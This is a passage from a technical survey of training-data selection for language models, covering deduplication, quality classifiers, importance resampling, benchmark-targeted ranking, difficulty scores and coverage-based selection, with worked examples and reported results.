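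Deduplication and weighting by copy count are therefore compatible, because finding the copies and deciding how many to keep are separate steps. A developer can remove the copies, record their number, and use it as a weight, as in the weighted coresets for clustering. The weight should grow much more slowly than the count, or it would undo the deduplication. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar compromise, in which the developers keep a few near copies from each group and use the count as one of many quality signals.

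A document's copy count works best when combined with a judgement of its text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* ranks each document by copy count and by classifier score, and uses the worse of the two ranks. A legal notice with 10,000 copies ranks low because its classifier score is low, while a good article that many sites have reposted ranks high on both.

### How failure looks

In September 2026 the Chinese technology site Leiphone published *BAT 集体重做「AI 预训练」，补「脏数据」的坑*, an article about companies redoing their pretraining because of "dirty data". It described a mid-sized developer that had added a crawl of technical blogs to its training data without checking it. Midway through training, after the model had begun to repeat itself in tests, the team discovered that many of the pages were machine-generated copies from scraper sites, with one paragraph repeated tens of thousands of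 times. The team had already used tens of thousands of hours of chip time, and it had to scrap the model.

Leiphone attributes the story to a former executive of a model company, quoted under a pseudonym, and does not name the developer. The repeated paragraph is a plausible cause, given what Lee and colleagues found about memorisation, but outsiders cannot check whether it was the only one. Exact hashing and MinHash could both have missed the paragraph if the text around it varied from page to page. A suffix array, or even a count of the most common lines in the crawl, would probably have found it before training began.

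## Scoring documents for quality or for likeness to a target

A deduplicated pool still contains advertisements, lists of keywords and other text that teaches a model little. Developers remove much of it with a quality filter, and the result depends heavily on the examples of good text they use to build the filter.

### How a quality filter works

The developer collects positive examples, the kind of text the language model should learn from, and draws an equal number of random documents from the pool as negatives. The developer trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier gives each document in the pool a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the document belongs with the positives. The developer keeps the highest-scoring documents, such as the top tenth.

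The classifier must use little compute per document because it runs on the whole pool. Many developers use fastText, a program that gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a list of numbers, averages these over the document, and computes the score from the average. The score barely depends on grammar or argument, so a page of nonsense with the right vocabulary could score well.

The negatives are a random sample of the pool, so some of them are good pages. This does little harm, because the developer only needs a ranking, and good pages are still more common among the positives.

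### Comparing filters and positive examples

Until 2024 it was hard to tell which filter worked best, because each team tested its own on a different model with different training settings. Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) built a common testbed, DCLM, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, fixed training recipes and 53 tests. They compared seven filters by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens selected by each. The scores below are averages over 22 of the tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

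| Filter | What it keeps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules and deduplication only | Everything that passes | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| SemDeDup | One page from each group with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Pages resembling the positives | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model rates as helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages that a small model predicts well | 29.0 |
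| Average top-k logits | Pages where a small model is confident of its likeliest words | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | Pages resembling the positives | 30.2 |

The crudest classifier, fastText, did best, scoring one point higher than the next method. Three of the filters did worse than no further filtering. Li and colleagues could not measure how much scores vary between training runs, so fastText's lead is uncertain.

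The choice of positives mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on the top-scoring 10% of documents. Using Wikipedia as the positives gave a score of 35.7. A mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, gave 37.5. The best result, 41.0, came from instruction-style texts, which combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written requests and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. These texts resemble the tests more than an encyclopaedia does, since most tests also ask a question and expect an answer.

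Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. Their final data set, DCLM-Baseline, uses the fastText filter with the instruction-style positives. A model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this set, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. That was close to the 66% scored by Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

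A developer can also have a large language model judge the pages directly. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Their prompt focused on primary and middle school knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages. Rating all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small model to predict the ratings from each page's embedding. Running the small model on the whole pool took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours.

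Keeping pages with a predicted rating of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the pool. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from the filtered and unfiltered sets. The filter raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

The filter favoured pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and program code better than the other model did, but predicted broad web text and Reddit posts worse. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise, because stricter filtering improved results on tests of knowledge but lowered them on others, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

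### Matching the mix of a target set

A filter that keeps only the highest-scoring documents can lose variety. Suppose a pool is 90% forum posts and 10% encyclopaedia articles, and the target set is half of each. Because articles are more common in the target set than in the pool, they would score higher than forum posts, and the top 1% of documents would all be articles.

DSIR, or data selection with importance resampling, avoids this by drawing documents at random with unequal chances. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, give each document the weight

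w = p(document) / q(document),

where p is its probability in the target text and q its probability in the pool. In the example above, a forum post has a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and an article 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Each article is nine times as likely to be drawn as each post, but there are nine times as many posts. A 1% sample therefore comes out almost exactly half and half, like the target set.

The probability of a whole document is hard to estimate directly, so DSIR counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It hashes them into 10,000 buckets and divides each bucket's frequency in the target set by its frequency in the pool. A document's weight is the product of these ratios for all its words and pairs. If "protein" makes up 4% of the target text and 1% of the pool, each occurrence multiplies the weight by 4. A word with the reverse percentages divides it by 4. These counts take so little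 computation that Xie and colleagues selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on a single machine without a GPU.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that multiplying the ratios creates a bias towards short documents. With the frequencies above, and ignoring all other words, a typical pool document of 100 words contains "protein" once and "sale" four times, so its weight is 4 / 4⁴ = 1/64. A document of 200 words with the same mix has a weight of 1/4,096, so it is 64 times less likely to be drawn, even though it is equally relevant. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios reduces this bias. Xie and colleagues' main experiments used examples of exactly 256 tokens, which probably kept it small.

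In those experiments, Xie and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa more training on text selected for each of eight classification tasks. The average score was 83.8 with DSIR and 82.6 with random text. Keeping the documents that an ordinary classifier scored highest gave 83.7, so for a narrow target DSIR's variety made almost no difference. It helped more when they trained a general model from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target. DSIR then beat random selection by 2 to 2.5 points on a set of language tests, and it beat a classifier with a randomly varying threshold, the method used for GPT-3, by a similar margin.

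Choosing the wrong target can lower scores by more than these methods usually raise them. When Xie and colleagues trained models for each task on the text selected for the least suitable other task, scores fell by 6% on average, and by 30% for a task about biased news articles.

### Ranking pages by benchmark questions

Li and colleagues found their positives by trying several candidates and seeing which gave the best results on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* takes the more direct route of using the benchmarks themselves as the target. Researchers at Apple developed the method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, in 2025. It has three steps:

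1. Compute embeddings for more than 14,000 benchmark examples and for 10 million documents sampled from the pool, less than 0.1% of it.
2. For each benchmark example, rank all 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that it gets for any example.
3. Label the top 10% of these documents as positives and the rest as negatives, train a fastText classifier on them, and use it to score the whole pool.

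The examples come from the training questions that accompany most benchmarks, not from the test questions. By default, the developers keep the highest-scoring documents until they have 10% of the pool's tokens.

Using the best rank favours pages that are very relevant to at least one example. Suppose a page on the boiling point of water ranks 5th for one science question and near the bottom for every other example, while a general magazine article ranks about 100,000th for all of them. The science page scores much better. To reach the top 10%, a document has to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one example. Models trained on documents selected this way averaged 62.2% on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.2% when the score rewarded average relevance to all the examples. Replacing the separate examples with a single average point for all the benchmarks also lowered the result, to 58.3%.

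The second step is important. A fastText classifier trained directly to tell benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, but the data it selected gave only 59.7%. It could probably succeed by recognising the format of a question, which is little help in finding web pages that contain useful knowledge. BETR's classifier has the harder task of telling relevant web pages from others, and was right about 76% of the time.

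When the developers replaced fastText with small language models, classifier accuracy rose to as much as 82%, but benchmark results stayed the same or fell slightly. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that for a filter that sorts pages into fine grades of quality, the classifiers that agreed best with quality judgements also selected the best training data. Agreement may matter more when developers use the whole range of scores than when they apply a single cut-off.

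BETR's developers measured its benefit by training more than 500 models with budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. They fitted curves to the results to estimate the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute a baseline needs to reach the same accuracy. The multiplier was 2.1 overall compared with DCLM-Baseline (1.8 on one web pool and 2.5 on another) and 4.7 compared with unfiltered data. The benefit varied greatly between benchmarks. On the second pool, the multiplier over unfiltered data was 10.4 for the easier ARC questions but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Facts about science are concentrated in certain pages, whereas a model can learn how pronouns work from almost any text.

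### Tuning the data to the test

An obvious objection is that BETR tailors a model to the benchmarks used to evaluate it. The developers tested this by dividing the benchmarks into two sets, the ten "Core" benchmarks used above and 39 others. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first pool.

| Training data | Average on the 10 Core benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
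|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 10 Core benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The model trained on data selected to target the Core benchmarks scored highest on them and lowest on the other benchmarks. Targeting a single benchmark had more extreme effects. In a smaller experiment, targeting MMLU gave an MMLU score of 53%, while targeting WinoGrande gave 28% on the same test, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

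When BETR was tested on benchmarks it had not targeted, it still beat DCLM-Baseline, but its advantage shrank from 1.7 points to 0.2 on the first pool and from 1.6 to 0.7 on the second. Training on unfiltered data from the first pool gave a score of 63.3 on the Core benchmarks, so just over half of BETR's gain over unfiltered data carried over to benchmarks it had not targeted. The multiplier of 2.1 therefore describes how much BETR reduces the computing needed when the developer knows the tests in advance. The reduction is probably smaller for abilities that nobody has written a test for.

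BETR's developers accept that this is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. They reply that other methods do the same thing less openly, since researchers adjust their filters until benchmark scores go up. DCLM-Baseline is an example. Most of the 39 other benchmarks come from the tests that Li and colleagues used while developing it, which may be why it did as well on them as the BETR version that targeted them.

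The developers propose easing this conflict by targeting many different benchmarks. Results on the Core benchmarks did not improve as the number of other benchmarks in the target rose from one to five, but improved steadily after that. The developers also expect the conflict to ease in larger models, for which lighter filtering works better.

The reply is a convincing criticism of other methods, but it doesn't remove the objection. All the benchmarks in both sets are short tests with definite answers, so even the disjoint experiment provides little evidence about skills such as writing a long report. The developers also did not check whether the gains last through later training stages.

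A target set doesn't have to contain test questions. *DAiSy* (2026) describes a method that selects data during training. It improved benchmark results when the target was a set of highly rated FineWeb-Edu pages with no benchmark items. Choosing text only for its similarity to the target made the model much worse at predicting general web text.

### Removing noise

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), also from Apple, found that training a model on quality-filtered data often doesn't make it better at predicting the filter's positive examples. It should if the usual explanation of quality filters were right, which is that the positives are ideal training text, too scarce to train on alone, and that the filter finds more text like them.

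They filtered a large web data set with several sets of positives, keeping progressively smaller shares of it, and trained 350-million-parameter models on what remained. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose, while the loss on the positives fell at first and then rose. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the positives worse than a model trained on the unfiltered data. Stricter filtering kept improving both measures only when the positives came from ARC itself.

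The reason lies in what the classifier computes. A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of positives and pool documents, gives a document the score

p / (p + q),

where p is its probability among the positives and q its probability in the pool. This ranks documents by the ratio p / q, the same ratio that DSIR uses as a weight. A document does well if it is common among the positives and rare in the pool. Imagine three kinds of text:

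| Kind of text | Share of positives | Share of pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Plain explanations | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Chat | 10% | 67% | 0.15 |

A filter that keeps a third of the pool removes the chat and keeps text similar to 90% of the positives. A filter that keeps 3% leaves only worked solutions. The model then trains on no plain explanations, which are the most common kind of positive, and its average loss on the positives rises.

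In effect, a strict filter also selects among the positives, favouring those that look least like ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one set of positives into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top tenth fell steadily, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The top tenth was also closest to the ARC questions in embedding space. The positives that resemble web text probably include the poorest ones, so neglecting them can improve benchmark scores.

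Importance sampling reproduces the whole mix of positive examples, including kinds that a strict filter would underrepresent. Nait Saada and colleagues tried a version of it with OpenOrca, a varied collection of instructions and answers, as the target. It gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the filter did, but lower accuracy on the benchmark. When they used the benchmark as the target, importance sampling also did better than the filter on the benchmark. Copying the target is therefore more useful when the target contains exactly what the model should learn than when it only roughly indicates this.

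An earlier result from Li and colleagues fits this account. When they replaced a third of the lightly cleaned C4 data set with text from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, the average score rose from 23.7 to 25.9. But the score fell from 31.1 to 29.5 when they did the same to a version of DCLM-Baseline, from which a filter had already removed most of the noise.

Nait Saada and colleagues go further and argue that filtered data can be better than the positives themselves, even when there are enough positives to train on. Their evidence for this is weaker. They took the 20% of the web data most like OpenOrca and called it the high-quality set, then used it as positives for a second filter and kept the top 1%. The model trained on the first set reached 50.1% accuracy, and the one trained on the second reached 53.8%. But the first set was loosely filtered web text, so the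 experiment mainly shows that two rounds of filtering can beat one, not that filtered web pages are better than a large supply of carefully written text.

### What "quality" means

On this account, a document's quality score depends on both the positive examples and the pool it is compared with. The same encyclopaedia article would score higher in a pool of forum posts than in a pool of reference works. BETR's developers accordingly retrained the DCLM classifier with new negatives when they moved to another pool.

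Different filters also select different documents. BETR's two versions and DCLM-Baseline had only 19% of their top documents in common. The BETR version aimed at the 39 other benchmarks shared 32% with DCLM-Baseline, yet the two produced models with almost the same scores. Quite different selections can evidently work equally well, so there may be no single best part of the web.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier enough for it to pass the filter. A developer who looks only at the scores could wrongly conclude that the rewritten text contains more knowledge.

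Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality. Clean data passes if a model trained on it predicts *the dirty data* better than a model trained on the dirty data does. No clean data could pass with a perfect learner, which would always do best by training on the kind of text it will be tested on. Real training is imperfect, so cleaner text can be easier to learn from.

Nait Saada and colleagues made data sets in which some documents had their words shuffled. These sets passed the test because training on sets with fewer shuffled documents gave better predictions on sets with more, except when the training set had no shuffled documents. Sets of web pages with higher and lower classifier scores did not pass. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that classifier scores reflect similarity of style or subject more than general quality, and that filtering by them is best seen as matching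 the training data to the tests used to evaluate the model.

Their test is demanding. A collection of chemistry textbooks would probably fail it against a pool of football forums, because a model trained on chemistry would predict football talk badly, even though the textbooks would be better for teaching a model chemistry.

### Quality filters across languages

Most of this work concerns English. Many languages have too few good positive examples to train their own classifier, so researchers at EPFL have tried to transfer quality scores from one language to another. They use multilingual embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together regardless of language.

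Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, filtered French web pages with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of a classifier trained on French. They also trained models of 1 billion parameters on the pages each filter selected. The average accuracy was 41.5% with the Nordic filter, 40.9% with the French one and 39.5% with no filter.

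The Nordic filter's lead over the French one is smaller than the 0.8-point difference that Turki and colleagues saw when they changed only the random sample used to train a classifier. This suggests that the foreign filter worked about as well as the native one. They acknowledge that it may have learned to recognise formatting that good sources share in every language, such as the layout of Wikipedia pages. Such a filter could still be useful, but it would be vulnerable to imitation of style, as the English ones are.

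Turki and colleagues got a further small gain by choosing harder negatives. After training a first classifier, they took pages that scored between the median and the top quarter of the pool, which were typically fluent but uninformative. Using these as negatives for a second classifier raised the French result from 40.9% to 41.7%. The best share of pages to keep also varied. For French, keeping 15% with a multilingual filter gave 42.1%, compared with 40.6% for the usual 10%.

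Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) took a second approach in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict these scores from the embeddings of the original pages, so that later pages could be scored without translation.

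For models with 1 billion parameters, the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter gave an average accuracy of 41.4% and the adapted DCLM filter 40.9%, compared with 41.2% for the best earlier multilingual filter and 38.5% without a classifier. With 8 billion parameters, all three filters gave results within 0.3 points of one another and less than one point above unfiltered data. In the larger model's training, the filters affected only the last 63 billion tokens, after the model had trained on 9.5 trillion, so they had little chance to make a difference.

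The two English classifiers performed about equally well here. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.9 when trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and 41.9 when trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Those data sets also differed in text extraction and deduplication. The new result suggests that the classifiers may account for only part of the gap.

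A filter based on English judgements might discard pages about other cultures. Sabolčec and colleagues tested the larger models on everyday cultural knowledge from many countries. The models scored 61.6% with the filter trained on all 100 languages, almost the same as with the best earlier multilingual filter. They scored 59.3% with a version trained only on English, which suggests that a filter should be trained on some text from the languages it will be used on.

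For languages outside the 100, Sabolčec and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with ratings from three large language models and found a positive correlation in nearly every case. This means the classifier can apply its English criteria to languages it has not seen. The researchers did not have enough data or suitable tests to train and compare models in these languages, so it is still unknown whether the criteria select good training text there.

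## Preferring hard examples and covering the whole range

A difficulty score depends only on how well a model predicts each example, so unlike a quality filter, it doesn't need examples of good text. Selection by difficulty favors hard examples on the assumption that a model learns little from those it already predicts well. But a selection made up only of hard examples can leave out whole kinds of text, and random samples have often worked better.

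### The main difficulty scores

The simplest score is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A developer can compute it with an existing language model in one forward pass over the pool. *PPL-Factory* (2026) describes a version that first packs the texts into blocks of equal length to make their scores comparable.

Researchers developed most of the other scores for classifiers, and compute them while a model trains. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced EL2N, which measures the error early in training:

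EL2N = the average, over several training runs, of ‖p − y‖.

Here p lists the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and y has a 1 for the right answer and a 0 for each of the others. The length ‖p − y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.9 for the right one gives a score of 0.14, and a probability of 0.1 gives 1.27. For a text, researchers average the score over its tokens. Paul and colleagues used ten runs because scores from a single run worked less well. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as much computing as one run of 200 epochs.

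A forgetting event occurs when a model misclassifies an example it had classified correctly at the previous check. An example's score is the number of these events over a training run. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) found that models forget some examples often and others never, and that leaving out many of the examples did not reduce accuracy.

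Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability p_e of the right answer after each of E epochs and computed

confidence μ = (1/E) × the sum of p_e, and
variability σ = the square root of (1/E) × the sum of (p_e − μ)².

If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence (their mean) is 0.5 and the variability (their standard deviation) is 0.29. Both scores come from a single training run, but that run has to cover the whole pool. These scores and forgetting events don't suit ordinary pretraining, because a model sees most documents only once.

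### Useful examples and broken ones

Examples with high difficulty scores may be informative or may contain errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues called an example "hard to learn" if the model's confidence in its label stayed low throughout training, and "ambiguous" if that confidence varied widely. Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) reports that hard-to-learn examples also score as hardest on its measure, which compares a model's predictions with and without the input.

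Hard examples can still be the best to keep. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on different thirds of the WinoGrande training set and tested its accuracy on WinoGrande and on WSC, a separate set of pronoun questions.

| Training examples | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
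| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 |

The hardest third did well partly because WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels carefully, so few of them were wrong. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous examples, less than a quarter of the data, the model failed to learn the task. Replacing some of these with easy examples solved the problem.

Paul and colleagues found a similar limit with images. They sorted the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on different ranges of scores, each containing 40% of the data. Accuracy rose as the range moved towards harder images, but the best range left out about 500 of the hardest. When they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, the best range left out more.

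In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) also tested forgetting events and EL2N. They found that choosing the hardest images fails badly when many labels are wrong. Even with clean labels, a very small set of the easiest images trained a better model than an equally small set of the hardest, and a random set did better than either. They concluded that very small sets need both easy and hard examples.

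Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tried to separate useful examples from broken ones by subtracting the loss of a second model:

score = loss of the model in training − loss of a reference model trained on separate data.

Suppose a list of serial numbers has a loss of 9 under both models, and a clear page about a disease has a loss of 5 under the model in training but 2 under the reference model. The list scores 0 and the page scores 3. A text that the model has already learned also scores close to 0. One weakness of the method is that it gives a low score to a rare but true fact that is missing from the reference model's data, because the reference model predicts it badly too.

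During training, the method scores a large random batch and trains only on the examples with the highest scores. Scoring ten candidates for each example used takes about 3.3 times as much computing as the training step. On a million web photographs of clothing, many with wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps. With ten candidates per example, that would reduce the total computing only about fourfold. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that the method also needs computing to train the reference model and run it once over the whole training set, though a developer can spread this over many runs.

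In language models, each token has its own loss, so individual tokens can be selected instead of whole examples. *ssToken* (2025) describes one such method, RHO-1, which uses the same subtraction to choose tokens. The reference model is a copy of the main model with extra training on good text for the task. RHO-1 is meant to improve what the main model learns. It saves little computing per step, because the main model still has to process the whole text.

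### Perplexity pruning in pretraining

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested difficulty scores on web text for pretraining. They took 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl, already cleaned with simple rules, and scored them with language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They kept between 10% and 70% of the text, choosing the lowest, middle or highest part of the perplexity range. They then trained models of 124 million parameters for 33 billion tokens, repeating the text as needed.

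Training on examples from the middle of the range worked best, and training on the easiest ones worked worst. With the largest scoring model, training on the middle 50% lowered perplexity on new web text by 0.97% compared with training on the full data. Training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. The best selections based on EL2N or on how much of a text a model could recite from memory did about as well as random selections.

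The new web text came from the same source as the training pool, so the middle half passes Nait Saada and colleagues' strict test of quality, which requires a model trained on the selection to predict the original pool better than a model trained on the pool itself. But the improvement was small. In Marion and colleagues' models of 1.5 billion parameters, the middle range gave up to 1.5% lower perplexity than the full data. Some random subsets also did better than the full data, so part of the gain may have come from something other than the choice of text.

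The scoring also took 32 times as much computing as training one of the small models, because running a 52-billion-parameter model over 7.6 billion tokens takes about 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Scoring with a 124-million-parameter model took much less computing, but the best result with those scores was 2.2% worse. A developer would have to use the larger model's scores to train many models, or one model much larger than the small ones, to make up for the computing spent on scoring.

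A later experiment suggests that the highest-ranked text can give disappointing results partly because it lacks variety. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a large web data set. Average accuracy on five tests was 62.7% with the 100 billion tokens that a perplexity method ranked highest, 63.2% with a random sample of the whole pool, and 63.9% with a random sample of the top 700 billion tokens. Using another set of quality ratings, the researchers found that the highest-scoring texts were unusually similar to one another. They then converted 11 ratings into four uncorrelated scores and took the best texts on each, which raised the accuracy to about 66%.

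### Difficulty scores against random selection

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether difficulty scores help choose fine-tuning data for current language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions: Social IQa (social situations), CommonsenseQA (general common sense) and CosmosQA (understanding everyday stories). They chose these sets because fine-tuning on each full set raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

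They compared five scores:

- perplexity
- confidence, with low values counting as hard
- variability
- variance of gradients (VoG), which measures how much the gradients of the model's output with respect to the input change between epochs
- pointwise V-usable information (PVI), which measures how much the question helps the model to predict the answer, with low values counting as hard.

PVI uses two fine-tuned copies of the model, one trained on questions with answers and the other on the answers alone:

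PVI = log₂ p(answer | question) − log₂ p(answer).

If the probability of the right answer is 0.8 with the question and 0.2 without it, the PVI is 2 bits. A negative value means the question lowers the probability of the right answer, which can be a sign of a wrong label.

For each score, Pandia and colleagues kept the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the examples and compared the results with those from random subsets of the same size. Random selection was competitive throughout and often best. Among the difficulty scores, variability worked best on Social IQa and VoG worked best on the other two data sets. Most methods, including random selection, nearly matched the accuracy of training on all the data once they kept half of it.

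Computing the scores can also cancel the saving. Perplexity needs one forward pass. Confidence, variability and VoG need three epochs of fine-tuning on the full data, which takes nine times as much computing as perplexity, so they could save computing only on later runs. PVI needs 18 times as much computing as perplexity.

### Measuring coverage

Moser and colleagues define coverage as the share of the data distribution that lies within a chosen distance of at least one selected example. Pandia and colleagues instead embed every example with the model they are about to fine-tune, group the embeddings into k clusters of similar examples, and compare how the pool and the subset are spread over those clusters.

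Let P be the share of the pool in each cluster, Q the share of the subset, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ × the sum of P log(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q log(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the clusters. It is 0 when the subset has the same mix as the pool. If the pool is split evenly between two clusters, a subset split 55 to 45 has a divergence of 0.001, one split 90 to 10 has 0.10, and one drawn from a single cluster has 0.22, using natural logarithms.

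Random subsets had the lowest average divergence for every model, data set and size. Across methods and sizes, lower divergence went with higher accuracy. The rank correlations between divergence and accuracy were:

| Data set | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| CosmosQA | −0.87 | −0.88 |
| Social IQa | −0.81 | −0.90 |

These correlations probably overstate the importance of coverage. Each combines subsets of different sizes, and a larger subset tends both to resemble the pool more closely and to train a better model, so size alone could produce a strong negative correlation. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that coverage causes the higher accuracy. Correlations calculated separately for each subset size would have been more convincing.

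### One example from each cluster

Pandia and colleagues then built a selection method from the same idea. To keep 500 examples, it groups the pool into 500 clusters and takes one example at random from each. Computing the embeddings takes one forward pass, the same as computing perplexity.

On the three question sets, this method did about as well as random selection. Its accuracy rose more steadily as the subset grew, and with 25% of the data it was close to the accuracy from training on all of it. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster did no better than taking a random one, and did worse at small sizes. D2, an existing method that balances difficulty and variety, sometimes did worse than the model without any fine-tuning.

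The method helped more on a varied pool. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of a 50,000-example sample of Tulu 3, a mixture of instruction data from many fields. They tested it on MMLU, the reasoning problems in BBH, and HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs.

| Test (result with all data) | Share kept | Highest perplexity | Random | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
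| MMLU (62.2) | 1% | 61.6 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| | 5% | 61.0 | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| | 25% | 61.7 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| BBH (48.5) | 1% | 11.5 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| | 5% | 47.2 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| | 25% | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (45.9) | 1% | 6.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| | 5% | 30.3 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| | 25% | 31.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

The clearest result is that the 500 examples with the highest perplexity gave very low scores on BBH and HumanEval. The 500 most variable examples did almost as badly.

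The advantage of clustering over random selection is less certain. Clustering scored higher on MMLU at every size tested, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On BBH the two were close, and on HumanEval random selection was well ahead at 5% but behind at 10% and above. The results table includes no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the best subset scored more than 5 points below the full data on HumanEval, which suggests that programming needed more examples than these subsets contained.

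### k-center and facility location

Other methods optimise coverage directly. The k-center method chooses examples to minimise the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest chosen one. Finding the best set is impractical for large pools, so developers use a greedy version, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen. This guards against large gaps but favours outliers. A page of random characters is far from everything else, so the method would choose it early.

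Facility location rewards a subset for how well it represents every item in the pool. It gets its name from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. The value of a subset S is

F(S) = the sum, over every item in the pool, of its similarity to the closest item in S.

Take four documents, A, B, C and D. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, C and D have 0.8, and every other pair has 0.1. Each document has a similarity of 1 to itself. The values of the possible first choices are:

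- A or B: 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1
- C or D: 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0.

The greedy method first takes A (B would do equally well). Adding B would then raise the total only from 2.1 to 2.2, because A already represents B well. Adding C raises it to 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.7, so the method takes C. If A and B had the highest quality scores, a method that ranked each document separately would take both and leave C and D unrepresented.

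The value added by B fell from 2.1 to 0.1 once A was in the subset. Because added value can only shrink as the subset grows, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total. Facility location is also less likely to select outliers. Suppose the pool contains a page of random characters with a similarity of 0 to the other four. After choosing A, the greedy k-center method would choose that page next because it is farthest away. Facility location would still choose C, which adds 1.6 to the total, while the page would add only 1.

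Facility location compares every document with every other, which is impractical for a whole pool of web documents. Developers have to divide the pool into small batches or use a measure of variety that takes less compute.

### Leverage scores

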